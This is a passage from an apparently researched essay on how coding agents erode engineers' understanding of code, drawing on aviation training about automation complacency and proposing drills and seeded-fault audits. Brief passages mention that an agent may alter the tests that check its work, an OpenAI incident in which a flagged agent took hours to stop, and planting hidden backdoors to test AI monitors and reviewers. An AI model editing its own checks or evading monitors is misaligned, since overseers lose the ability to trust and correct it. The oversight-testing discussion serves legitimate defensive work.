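Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe that trial in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 developers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and the library's concepts.

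The group with AI scored about 50% on the quiz, compared with about 65% for the group without it. (Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, but it was 4.15 points out of 27, or 15%.) The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, and the group without AI did better at every level of experience.

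The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. People without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for people with AI, and had to fix them on their own. That practice may explain why they did better.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant, and sorted 24 of them into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
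|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |

The 12 people who used the assistant for help understanding averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The 12 who relied on it to write or fix code averaged about 33%. These groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with, so asking a few good questions may not be enough to close the gap. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, also warns that this part of the analysis doesn't establish cause.

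People who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it in, which suggests that thinking matters more than typing. Requiring engineers to type out an agent's code would therefore probably waste their time.

Nobody in this trial knew Trio at the start, so it couldn't test whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have. The result does support Bainbridge's concern about the next generation. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more than a chat assistant does, because agents require less involvement.

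Other research on AI and learning is mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) covers several experiments, including *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. In another, Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants access to an AI assistant, which raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. This modest gain mostly lasted for at least a week and was concentrated among people who asked for explanations. A set of trials with 1,222 participants instead found a moderate drop in unaided performance, mostly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. But in both cases, as in the Trio trial, people who had the AI do the work fared worse.

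Longer-term evidence is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice that the paper associates with AI use was linked to slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had reached the top student competitions. The paper interprets this to mean that strong programmers use AI to add to their practice, while others use it to avoid practising. People who would have improved slowly anyway may also have been more inclined to rely on AI.

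### Understanding code that an agent has just written

Several experiments have tested the other kind of knowledge by asking people about code they had just submitted. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) asked 55 students to recall a single line of their own code. Right after the session, 85% of those who had worked without AI recalled one accurately, compared with 48% of those who had used it. At a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. On one task, the students without AI had spent nearly twice as long with their code, which may explain much of the gap.

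Remembering a line differs from understanding it, and a reviewer can always reread the code. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) used a broader test in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Some had an agent that edited their files directly. Others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements.

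The students then answered questions about their own code without having all of it in front of them.

| Type of question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

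The widest gap is the least worrying, because people recognize code they wrote themselves. The gap in the third row is more serious, because a reviewer who doesn't know what a piece of code is for can hardly judge whether it does its job. But the agent group did just as well at predicting the effect of a change, which is perhaps the most useful ability of the four. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the page behaves even if they don't learn the code.

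Finally, the students had to extend their game with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, using only the limited chatbot. The agent group started from better code but lost most of that advantage, scoring neither significantly better nor worse than the others. The researchers estimate that the better starting code raised the agent group's score by about 18 percentage points and that weaker comprehension lowered it by about 20. These estimates are less secure than the simple comparison of scores, because the researchers did not assign students to understand their code well or badly and so had to rely on a statistical model.

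Reviewing the agent's edits did not seem to make up for not writing them. Students who accepted changes one file at a time answered more questions correctly than those who let changes through automatically (78% against 62%), but the groups had only seven and six students, and the first group knew more about web programming beforehand. Even that group scored below the chatbot group's average. If this holds at work, engineers will find it hard to get from code review the understanding they used to get from writing code.

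Students who used the agent rated their own understanding lower, and across both groups these ratings correlated with test scores. In the experiments with planted defects, by contrast, confidence did not predict whether people had found the fault. People may be better at sensing that they don't understand some code than at sensing that they have missed something in it. Most of the students still preferred the agent, and one said they rarely reviewed its changes despite knowing that this would be "detrimental in the long run".

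In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) had 20 students use both a coding agent and GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested code and answered questions. The students regularly used Copilot but had never used a coding agent. They solved 60% of their tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot, and a correct solution took about half as much of their own time with the agent. But 55% said they understood Copilot's output better. This is their opinion rather than a test result, and the preference was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

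The participants' comments are more informative than their ratings. One said the agent's work "seemed kind of hidden", and another said that Copilot's bad code and errors helped them understand the changes. That fits the Trio trial, where people who ran into more errors learned more. It also suggests that people could understand less as agents improve, because there would be fewer mistakes to puzzle over.

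### Code that somebody else has to change

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI-written code is harder for other developers to change, as it should be if the code itself is harder to understand. The study had 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, some with AI and some without. In the second, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and developed it further without AI.

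The new developers took about as long and produced code of about the same quality whether or not the original author had used AI. The experiment can't rule out a small difference in either direction, but a large one is unlikely. He et al. cite the experiment as evidence against the view that AI-written code is harder to maintain.

This is good news about the code, but it is weak evidence about comprehension debt. Everyone in the second phase was new to the code, regardless of who or what had written it. At work, engineers who have to change a colleague's code can usually ask the colleague why it resends requests after a delay. The experiment did not measure this advantage of human authorship, so its result is compatible with the finding that people understand less of what agents write for them. Borg and colleagues also ran the experiment in late 2024, before agents were common, and they name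 cognitive debt as a risk that still needs study.

### Whether anyone needs to understand the code

One could argue that this loss of understanding doesn't matter as long as an agent can explain the code on request and repair it when it breaks. Compilers offer a partial precedent. Programmers once wrote machine instructions by hand, but compilers now generate them from more readable languages, and few programmers read the result. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, point out that as it became impractical to inspect every instruction, people found other ways to check compilers, such as mathematical proofs and standard sets of tests. They also note that the analogy fails because an agent has to work out what a vague request means and may change the tests that are supposed to check its work.

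The reply is more convincing about repairing problems than about noticing them. Once someone reports that customers are getting double refunds, an agent could probably fix the code within minutes. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and Osmani argues that nobody can write a test for behaviour they haven't thought of. A second agent might well spot it, and will do so more often as agents improve. Even then, a person has to decide what the company wants to happen when the payment provider is slow, and they can't do that if they don't know there is a decision to make.

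Explanations are less dependable. In the earlier experiment with AI-written assertions, programmers were more confident when given incomplete explanations than when given none. Bainbridge also questioned displays so clear that an operator can take them in without thinking. People remember information better when they have to work out its meaning, so an effortless summary may teach them little. The people in the Trio trial who asked their own questions scored well, which suggests that explanations are most useful to someone who is already trying to understand.

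Ferris and Bonilla studied a case that tests the reply. Someone with no formal training in software used agents to build and run a platform that handles notes, scheduling and payroll for a healthcare practice. This operator could not realistically review the code. Agents wrote it and other agents reviewed it, while the operator tried out each change on a private copy of the system and decided what to release. The agents had no access to real patient data.

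This worked well for anything the operator could see, such as whether a page behaved properly, but failed most clearly for what they couldn't. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result, so if ten of 100 checks had failed to run and the other 90 had passed, it would have shown 100%. In the worst incident, a monitor misclassified long-running work as a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

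The operator learned not to trust a test "just because it passes" and began deliberately recreating failures to see whether the tests would catch them. So a person can supervise software without reading the code, at least for a while. But the operator still had to understand a good deal, including what each check covered and what its result could prove. This is a single case with no comparison, and the operator helped design the checks, so it can't show whether someone who could read the code would have found these problems sooner.

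The reply is therefore most convincing for software whose faults are easy to see and undo, such as a page layout or a prototype. It is much less convincing for payments, backups and access controls, where a fault can go unnoticed until it has caused damage. More reliable agents will cause fewer such faults, but they will also leave engineers with fewer failures to learn from. Bainbridge expected the same of industrial plants, and suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

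## How aviation trains pilots to stay engaged with automation

Airlines have decades of experience with the kind of operator training Bainbridge had in mind, and accidents have shaped much of that training. On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit a seawall just before the runway in San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the US, concluded in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) that the crew had not properly monitored the airplane's speed.

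### How three pilots missed a change of mode

The airplane was too high as it neared the airport. To bring it down faster, the pilot flying selected a different autopilot mode, but the airplane was below the altitude set in the system, so it started to climb. The pilot then switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. The pilot flying, the experienced captain who was monitoring, and an observer all failed to notice the change.

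Asiana's procedures required a steady approach by 500 feet above the airport. At that height the airplane's speed was right but falling, its engines were idling, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing and climbed away, which pilots call a go-around. At about 200 feet they realized they were too low and too slow, but they didn't start the go-around until they were below 100 feet, when the airplane could no longer climb in time.

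Complacency explains only part of the poor monitoring, which the investigators attributed to expectation, a heavier workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. They also found weaknesses in training and procedures. The pilot flying did not announce the new autopilot mode, although the airline's procedures required it, and the monitoring captain was probably busy with the flaps at that moment. The pilot flying also misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together. The captain was flying as an instructor for the first time, and had never practised supervising a trainee on a passenger flight with an experienced instructor watching.

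Asiana's policy emphasized full use of automation and did not encourage pilots to fly by hand on passenger flights. The investigators thought that with more manual practice in training, the pilot flying would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. This is an expert judgement about a single flight and can't be tested. The investigators also wanted simpler automation and a better low-speed warning, because the existing warning was designed for cruising, not landing.

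The NTSB made 27 recommendations after the crash, 15 of them to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. An FAA advisory committee, ACT ARC, later listed Asiana 214 with Colgan Air flight 3407 and Air France flight 447 as leading examples of failed monitoring. The committee thought weak airline procedures and poor training had contributed to such failures.

### Flying by hand

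US airlines must follow regulations on training. The FAA also gives advice in circulars and safety alerts, which airlines don't have to follow if they meet the regulations another way. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) has the most complete advice on automation and draws on years of accident and incident reports.

Pilots fly by hand for only a small part of an average flight, usually takeoff and landing. The FAA's safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) reported that manual handling errors had increased. It warned that continuous use of the autopilot could make pilots less able to recover quickly when something went wrong.

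The regulations therefore require pilots to practice flying by hand in training. The exercises include flying at low speed and with unreliable speed readings, and recovering from stalls, bounced landings and upsets, in which the airplane has pitched or rolled far beyond normal. The FAA had recently added several of these exercises when it issued a second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017).

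The FAA recommends manual practice on passenger flights but does not require it. It encourages airlines to let pilots fly the whole departure and arrival by hand from time to time, and occasionally the entire flight. The captain decides when this is sensible, based on factors such as weather, traffic and crew fatigue. Pilots should also practise with only part of the automation on, for instance steering by hand while the autothrottle manages power. A pilot used to flying with all of the automation or none of it could easily lose track of which system is controlling the speed.

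Neither alert specifies how much pilots should practice. In 2017 the FAA advised airlines against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supported them, and it repeated this advice in 2022. Regulators seem more confident that practice helps than they are about how much pilots need.

The FAA considers it a poor test to have a pilot fly only the last few miles to the runway by hand, with the wheels and flaps already set for landing, because this mostly shows whether the pilot can steer. It suggests starting during the descent, so that the pilot also has to plan the approach, manage height and speed, and respond to changes from air traffic control. In one exercise it suggests, the pilot flies a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out, without the autothrottle or the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer.

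### Watching and speaking up

At any moment, one airline pilot is assigned as the pilot flying and the other as the pilot monitoring. The pilot flying stays responsible for the airplane's path even when the autopilot is on, and avoids distracting tasks. If the pilot flying needs to do something else, they first hand over control, and both pilots confirm the change aloud. The pilot monitoring compares what the airplane is doing with what it should be doing. US regulations require airlines to define these duties and train pilots in them, but leave much of the detail to each airline.

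The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) gives an example. If the airplane is slightly above its proper path, the pilot monitoring calls "one dot high", a reference to marks on an instrument. The pilot flying replies "correcting" and brings the airplane back to the path. If the pilot flying doesn't respond to two such calls, the pilot monitoring may take over and announce a go-around. Agreeing on this rule before the flight should make it easier for a junior pilot to overrule a captain.

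Pilots practise speaking up as part of crew resource management, which teaches crews to make good use of the available people, equipment and information. They learn to point out a problem first, then suggest what to do, and take control only if that fails. They also learn to divide work and deal with interruptions. Airlines must provide this training, but it was evidently not enough on Asiana 214, where three people could see the same instruments.

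Badly designed procedures can make monitoring worse. One airline dropped a required passenger announcement at 10,000 feet because it distracted one pilot just when air traffic control was likely to send new instructions. Some airlines have also found that pilots reliably call out every change of automation mode until they get busy. A few now require callouts only for unexpected changes, except in critical phases of flight, when pilots must call out every change.

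In its 2017 circular, the FAA acknowledges that people find it hard to watch continuously for rare errors, and that pilots often do not realize their monitoring has lapsed. It also says that good procedures and training can improve monitoring significantly, but gives no figures.

### Knowing what the automation is doing

A small display in the cockpit shows which modes the autopilot and autothrottle are in. Instructors teach pilots to check it after every selection, watch whether the airplane responds as expected, and intervene if it does not. Some airlines turn this into a fixed routine, "confirm, activate, monitor, intervene". The regulations require training in the airline's policies for using automation, but not this routine.

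Pilots need to understand what each mode does as well as read its name on the display. Seeing the word HOLD would not have helped a pilot who thought the autothrottle was still controlling the speed. Instructors are therefore supposed to test whether pilots can predict what the automation will do next and explain why. The tests should include cases where the automation changes mode without a pilot's command or receives bad information from a faulty sensor.

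Pilots also learn to check whether the automation's figures are plausible. As a rule of thumb, an airliner needs about three nautical miles to descend 1,000 feet. A descent of 30,000 feet should therefore take about 90 miles, so a pilot who knows the rule will question a computed descent of only 40. The check takes seconds and catches only large errors, but pilots need it because they often miss their own mistakes. In an industry sample that the FAA cites, they failed to notice 44% of their errors in entering data or using the automation.

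### Failures in the simulator

Airline pilots regularly return to a simulator to practise failures too dangerous to create in flight. In one exercise, the trim system, which adjusts the tail to keep the nose steady, starts moving on its own and will not stop. The pilots take control by hand, carry out the first steps from memory, work out what has failed and go through a checklist. The FAA recommends that the exercise continue until they land the damaged airplane, because much of the difficulty remains after they stabilize it.

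No airline can train pilots for every possible failure, so the aim is to teach them to recognize the effects of a failure and respond, even when no checklist covers it. The FAA also acknowledges that many required exercises are now so familiar that they may not measure a pilot's real skill. It advises airlines to add surprises based on problems from their own safety records.

An experiment reported in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) supports this advice. Eighteen airline pilots faced three emergencies that regular training must cover. They responded correctly and similarly when the emergencies came as they usually do in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. The pilots had learned what to do but had little practice in recognizing when to do it. A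 good score in a predictable exercise is therefore weak evidence of how a pilot will perform in flight.

### Which skills fade

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) found more serious problems in other areas than in pilots' ability to control the airplane by hand, which has been regulators' main concern. Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and unusual flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The researchers graded the flying and asked the pilots at intervals what they were thinking about.

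The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the airplane well, though they said they seldom practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding the next navigation step, and recognizing a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

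The study tested a small group of pilots only once, so it could not measure how far each pilot's skills had declined. The link with mind wandering also does not prove that wandering causes the decline, since pilots who find navigation difficult may be less inclined to follow what the automation is doing. But the result fits the FAA's reading of accident and incident reports, in which errors in manual flight during unusual events often come from poor thinking. It also supports the FAA's preference for exercises that begin during the descent, because a pilot who steers only the last few miles is practising steering, the skill that seems to last best.

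### Why attention lapses in the cockpit

*Vigilance Impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) studied airline pilots doing routine monitoring. The pilots missed things because other tasks interrupted them or, when nothing did, because their minds wandered. They did not show the vigilance decrement familiar from laboratory studies.

The pilots often let their minds wander when it was unlikely to affect their monitoring, which is a sensible way to cope with a long flight. But when the monitoring left no safe time for this, they still let their minds wander and missed things as a result. Airlines can reduce interruptions by giving the monitoring pilot fewer other tasks, but that leaves more time for daydreaming. The FAA advises pilots to stay involved by "mentally flying" the airplane while the autopilot is on. This is reasonable advice, but it requires pilots to control their attention for hours,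 which the study suggests they cannot reliably do.

### Whether a second person helps

Two pilots should catch more than one. Suppose each would notice 60% of the failures that the automation does not report. If their lapses were independent, both would miss a failure 16% of the time:

0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

The crew would then catch 84%. But if both pilots trust the same display and relax at the same moments, the crew may catch barely more than 60%.

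In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) had students work alone or in pairs on a task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. They counted omission errors, in which people fail to respond to a problem because the automation did not flag it, and commission errors, in which people follow an automated instruction although other information contradicts it. Pairs made both kinds as often as individuals did. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

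The two results may differ because an automated instruction gives people something to check, and a warning about bias can prompt them to check it. When the automation gives no cue, they have to look for trouble on their own. Asiana 214 was closer to the second case, because the airplane's low-speed warning did not alert the crew in time.

The students were not pilots, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) followed up with professional crews in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*. The crews still showed the bias, and this time neither training about it nor display prompts to verify the automation's information had any detectable effect. Some pilots who responded to a false engine-fire message later remembered supporting signs that had not been there. Pilots with such memories would find it hard to learn from the mistake because they would believe they had checked.

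These experiments show that adding a second pilot does not remove automation bias. A second pilot can still share the work, take over if the first falls ill, and catch many mistakes that have nothing to do with automation. Defined duties and callouts might make the two pilots' lapses more independent, for instance by having each of them look at different information, but the experiments did not compare different procedures.

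The evidence for crew resource management as a whole has a similar gap. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of the training. Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and changed their behaviour as intended, but the review could not determine whether flights became safer. Airline accidents are so rare that a trial would need an enormous number of flights to detect a difference.

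### Letting trainees see the automation fail

Telling people that automation can fail had mixed results, so Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tried letting people see it fail during training. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some of them had seen the aid make a few wrong diagnoses in training. The researchers measured complacency directly by recording how much of the relevant information each person looked at before accepting the aid's advice.

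People who had seen the aid fail checked significantly more than those who had not, but many still did not check everything they needed to. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least, though some who checked too little still avoided the error.

This experiment is the best direct evidence that training can reduce complacency. It measured what people looked at, which is more convincing than asking them how careful they were. But it was small, the participants were not flying, and it did not show how long the effect lasts. Someone who sees a few failures in training and then has a year of reliable automation may gradually stop checking again. This is a reason to repeat the exercise, as airlines do, although nobody has used this experiment to work out how often.

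Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic in their 2010 review. They concluded that experts are as susceptible as beginners to complacency and automation bias, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The training that Bahner and colleagues tested reduced complacency without eliminating it, which is compatible with the review if "prevent" means "eliminate".

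### Returning the task to the person

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tried interrupting the automation instead of changing what people knew about it. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, participants did three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation much like the one in the 1993 experiment on complacency, except that an automated system monitored the engines.

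In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session and then returned it to the automation. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. Comparison groups left the task automated throughout.

All the groups detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then took manual control for ten minutes detected significantly more failures afterward than before. The improvement lasted until the 90-minute experiment ended, about 40 minutes later.

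The experiment does not show why the change helped. Doing the task may have reminded people how the engine instruments normally behave, or drawn their attention back to that part of the screen. The reason matters for airlines because, if people improve by practising the task they later monitor, flying by hand may make pilots better at watching the airplane's path but not at noticing a fuel problem. The experiment therefore supports brief returns to manual control, but it provides little evidence about how often an airline pilot should fly a whole arrival by hand.

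### What is compulsory and what has evidence

The table shows separately whether US airlines must follow each practice and how well evidence supports it, because the two may not match.

| Part of the training | What the rules require | Best evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Flying by hand | Specific exercises in training; practice on passenger flights is optional | Ten minutes of manual control improved later monitoring in a simulation |
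| Monitoring duties and callouts | Defined duties and training in them; airlines choose most of the wording | Accident investigations and professional judgement |
| Automation modes | Training in the airline's policies | Accident investigations and professional judgement |
| Crew resource management | Training for all crews | Better learning and behaviour; effect on safety unknown |
| Simulator failures | A set of standard emergencies; surprises are optional | Seeing automation fail increased checking in a small experiment |

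Professional judgement deserves some weight, because investigators have examined many accidents in detail and the same weaknesses recur. But they study flights that went wrong, and rarely know how many other crews skipped the same callout and landed safely. If most crews skip it, its absence before an accident is weak evidence that skipping it contributed. Airlines also adopted these practices along with better airplanes, warnings and air traffic control, so it is hard to credit any one of these changes with the industry's safety record.

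The strongest experimental results come from having people handle failures or take the task back for a while. Warning people about bias has weaker and inconsistent results. None of the training eliminated the problem. People still failed to notice what the automation did not report, people working in pairs missed the same things, and pilots' minds wandered when they had little to do.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

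Regulators have kept to the same approach. In January 2026, the FAA still listed its 2022 circular as active, and both alerts on manual flying remained on the FAA's *All Safety Alerts for Operators (SAFOs)*. The 2022 circular also refers airlines to the current edition of the circular on monitoring duties. In 2025, the FAA issued a new alert on the risks of visual approaches, the type Asiana 214 was flying. The European regulator, EASA, updated its own advice in June of that year with *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), which now refers to the FAA's circular, but EASA's recommendations are still not mandatory.

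Meanwhile, cockpit automation is expanding. In October 2026 the FAA proposed criteria for a system that would automate takeoff on the Embraer E195-E2, a regional jet (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*). Its promoters describe it as the first such system for commercial passenger jets. Takeoff is one of the few parts of a flight that pilots usually still fly by hand, so airlines that adopt the system may have to give pilots other chances to practice manual flying.

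In a 2022 filing for its *Survey of Industry's Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007*, the FAA explained that it was developing guidance for a future in which pilots would have fewer opportunities to use their manual skills. According to Massy-Beresford and Broderick in *ICAO Study*, a study for the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, found that many pilots already relied too much on automation and flew poorly by hand. Better automation may prevent more accidents than the loss of manual practice causes, but airlines will have to provide and pay for the practice that pilots used to get on the job.

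## Whether software teams have an equivalent of that training

Software teams have separate counterparts to most parts of a pilot's training, but no company appears to have published a programme that engineers must complete before they supervise coding agents and repeat at intervals, as airline pilots do. Some of these counterparts are well established because companies use them to prepare for outages. Others are personal habits, research methods or proposals.

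| Part of pilot training | Nearest software practice | How common it is | Evidence that it helps people oversee agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying by hand | Periods of coding without AI | Personal habit; no published company rule | No direct test |
| Monitoring duties and callouts | Assigned reviewers and written guidance | Very common | No known test of the guidance with agents' code |
| Predicting and explaining the automation | Comprehension audits | Proposal only | None yet |
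| Crew resource management | Assigned roles during an outage | Common at large online services | No known test with agents |
| Standard simulator failures | Incident drills and deliberate failures | Common at large online services, but no published case with agents | Professional judgement |
| Surprise failures | Seeded faults | Research, and tests of AI monitors | Good for measuring catch rates; training effect uncertain |

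### Drills and deliberate failures

In an incident drill, which engineers often call a game day, a team breaks something on purpose or reenacts a past outage, and the engineers on call must find the cause and restore the service. Netflix also built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down some of the company's servers at random during working hours. Chaos Monkey mainly tests whether the software keeps working when a server fails, while a drill also tests how well the engineers diagnose and fix the problem.

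Deliberately causing a failure could expose the double refund that reviewers missed. If an engineer makes the test version of the payment provider reply slowly, the billing service will resend its request and two refunds will appear in the records. This reveals the fault without anyone having to spot it in the code, but someone does have to think of slowing down the provider.

Drills would also suit cases where an agent starts doing something harmful, because people then have to act quickly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began looking at it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. A drill could show what causes such a delay, for instance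 that the person on call doesn't know how to stop the agent or doesn't have permission to do it.

Airline training exercises often take the automation away. In a software equivalent, engineers would diagnose an outage without their agent, or with one that confidently identifies the wrong component as the cause. There appears to be no published account from 2025 or 2026 of a company doing this. The person who ran the healthcare platform in Ferris and Bonilla's case study deliberately recreated failures, but did so to test the monitoring software.

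### Days without AI

Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026) reports that many engineers say they have stopped coding entirely, so they will practise it only if someone sets time aside.

A few people practise or recommend working without AI one day a week. In *No AI Mondays*, Adamakis (2025), a senior engineer, describes this as a personal habit adopted out of worry about losing skills. The open-source project htmx has published an essay in favour of "No AI Fridays". The blog Global Nerdy quotes the essay's argument that if AI makes people so much more productive, they can easily spare a day a week to limit its downsides.

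No company appears to have published a rule that its engineers must do this. Colorkrew's *Why AI Must Become a Core Engineering Capability* describes a five-day workshop the company held in February 2026 that required the reverse: participants had to generate all their code with AI. The workshop aimed to shift their effort from typing to framing problems and evaluating results, which is also useful practice but trains a different skill.

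A day a week is a fifth of an engineer's working time, and no experiment shows that anyone needs that much. In the flight simulation, ten minutes of manual control improved monitoring for the rest of the session. The content of the practice may matter more than the amount. An engineer who reviews payment code would probably learn more from fixing a payment bug by hand than from spending a whole Friday on an unrelated tool, because fixing the bug also teaches them how the billing service works.

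### Teaching people to review

Most programmers learn to review code by doing it and by reading what colleagues write. Zocdoc, a medical appointment booking service, says it is investing in "advanced code review" as a discipline, with strong judgement as the distinguishing skill. This is the closest thing to reviewer training from a named company, but investing in a discipline is not the same as running a course with exercises and results.

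Written advice is easier to find. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* tells reviewers to think about who or what wrote a PR before they look at the diff. It describes an agent as productive and literal, with no knowledge of the team's past incidents or of operational constraints not recorded in the repository. This is good advice for the refund feature. If only the on-call engineers know that the payment provider slows down at the end of every month, the agent has no reason to allow for it.

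But reading advice doesn't give reviewers practice, just as reading a circular about stalls doesn't teach a pilot to recover from one. For practice, a team would give a reviewer a change with a known fault, record what they find, and then show them what they missed. In the experiment with silent defects, participants did better after they saw their results, although there was no comparison group. A team needs a supply of known faults to run such exercises.

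### Seeded faults from Mills to the airport

A seeded fault is a known error that someone inserts to measure or train detection. According to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), Mills developed the technique in 1972 to estimate how many errors a program contained. One member of a testing team planted errors and another tried to find them. *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software*, a US standards bureau guide by Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky, includes error seeding among the methods for analysing tests.

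Mills's reasoning is the same as that of a biologist who estimates the fish in a lake by releasing some marked ones and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) sets out the formula, which in words is:

estimated real faults = planted faults × real faults found ÷ planted faults found

Suppose a team plants 20 faults in a batch of changes, and reviewers find 9 of them along with 18 real ones. The estimate is 20 × 18 ÷ 9 = 40 real faults, so about 22 are still in the code.

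The method can also be useful when reviewers find every planted fault. Suppose they find all 19 and no real ones. If there were one real fault, as easy to find as the planted ones, it would have to be the last of the 20 to turn up, and the chance of that is 1 in 20. The team can therefore be about 95% confident that no such fault remains, although a real fault that is harder to find could easily remain.

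For oversight of agents, the share of planted faults that reviewers catch is usually more interesting than the estimate of how many faults remain. *Facing the Facts* (2008) notes that people sometimes seed software with faults to measure how efficient a review process is.

Other industries test their staff this way as part of regulation. Pistillo and colleagues give two American examples. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray images airport screeners are watching, and records how often they notice. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the tester knows, alongside samples from real patients, or face sanctions.

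The attention checks that Hutchison and colleagues added to their coding tool apply the idea to AI suggestions. They did not warn the students, since a warning would have defeated the purpose, and the university's ethics board approved the deception. A student failed a check by accepting the wrong line without changing it at once. Software can apply that rule automatically, but the rule is slightly harsh because a student who noticed the mistake a minute later still failed. Failing the checks was also only weakly correlated with how well the finished program worked (−0.17). The checks seem to measure whether someone looked before accepting, which is useful to know but is only weak evidence of the quality of the result.

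Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to plant faults, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout their agents' work and report how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo Research has already done part of this by planting failures of varying severity in records of real agent sessions to test the automated approval systems in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to the report, no company has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what those systems pass on.

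A combined catch rate for monitors and people could hide a decline in human review, which it is meant to reveal. Suppose a monitor catches 80 of 100 planted faults and people catch 40% of the other 20, so 12 get through. If the people become careless and catch only 10%, 18 get through. The combined catch rate falls only from 88% to 82%, even though the human rate falls by three quarters. A company would need to report both the combined rate and the human rate.

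### How many faults a team has to plant

A reviewer who catches nine of 20 seeded faults has a measured catch rate of 45%, but the 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true rates that would fit this result, runs from about 26% to 66%. In the example above, the code would have about 27 real faults if the true rate were 66%, and about 69 if it were 26%.

With 90 of 200 faults, the measured rate is still 45%, but the interval narrows to between 38% and 52%, about a third as wide as with 20 faults.

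This limits what a team can do with the result. If ten engineers share 20 seeded faults, each gets two and can score only 0%, 50% or 100%, so it would be unfair to compare them. Even for the whole team, an improvement from nine faults caught to 13 could easily be chance.

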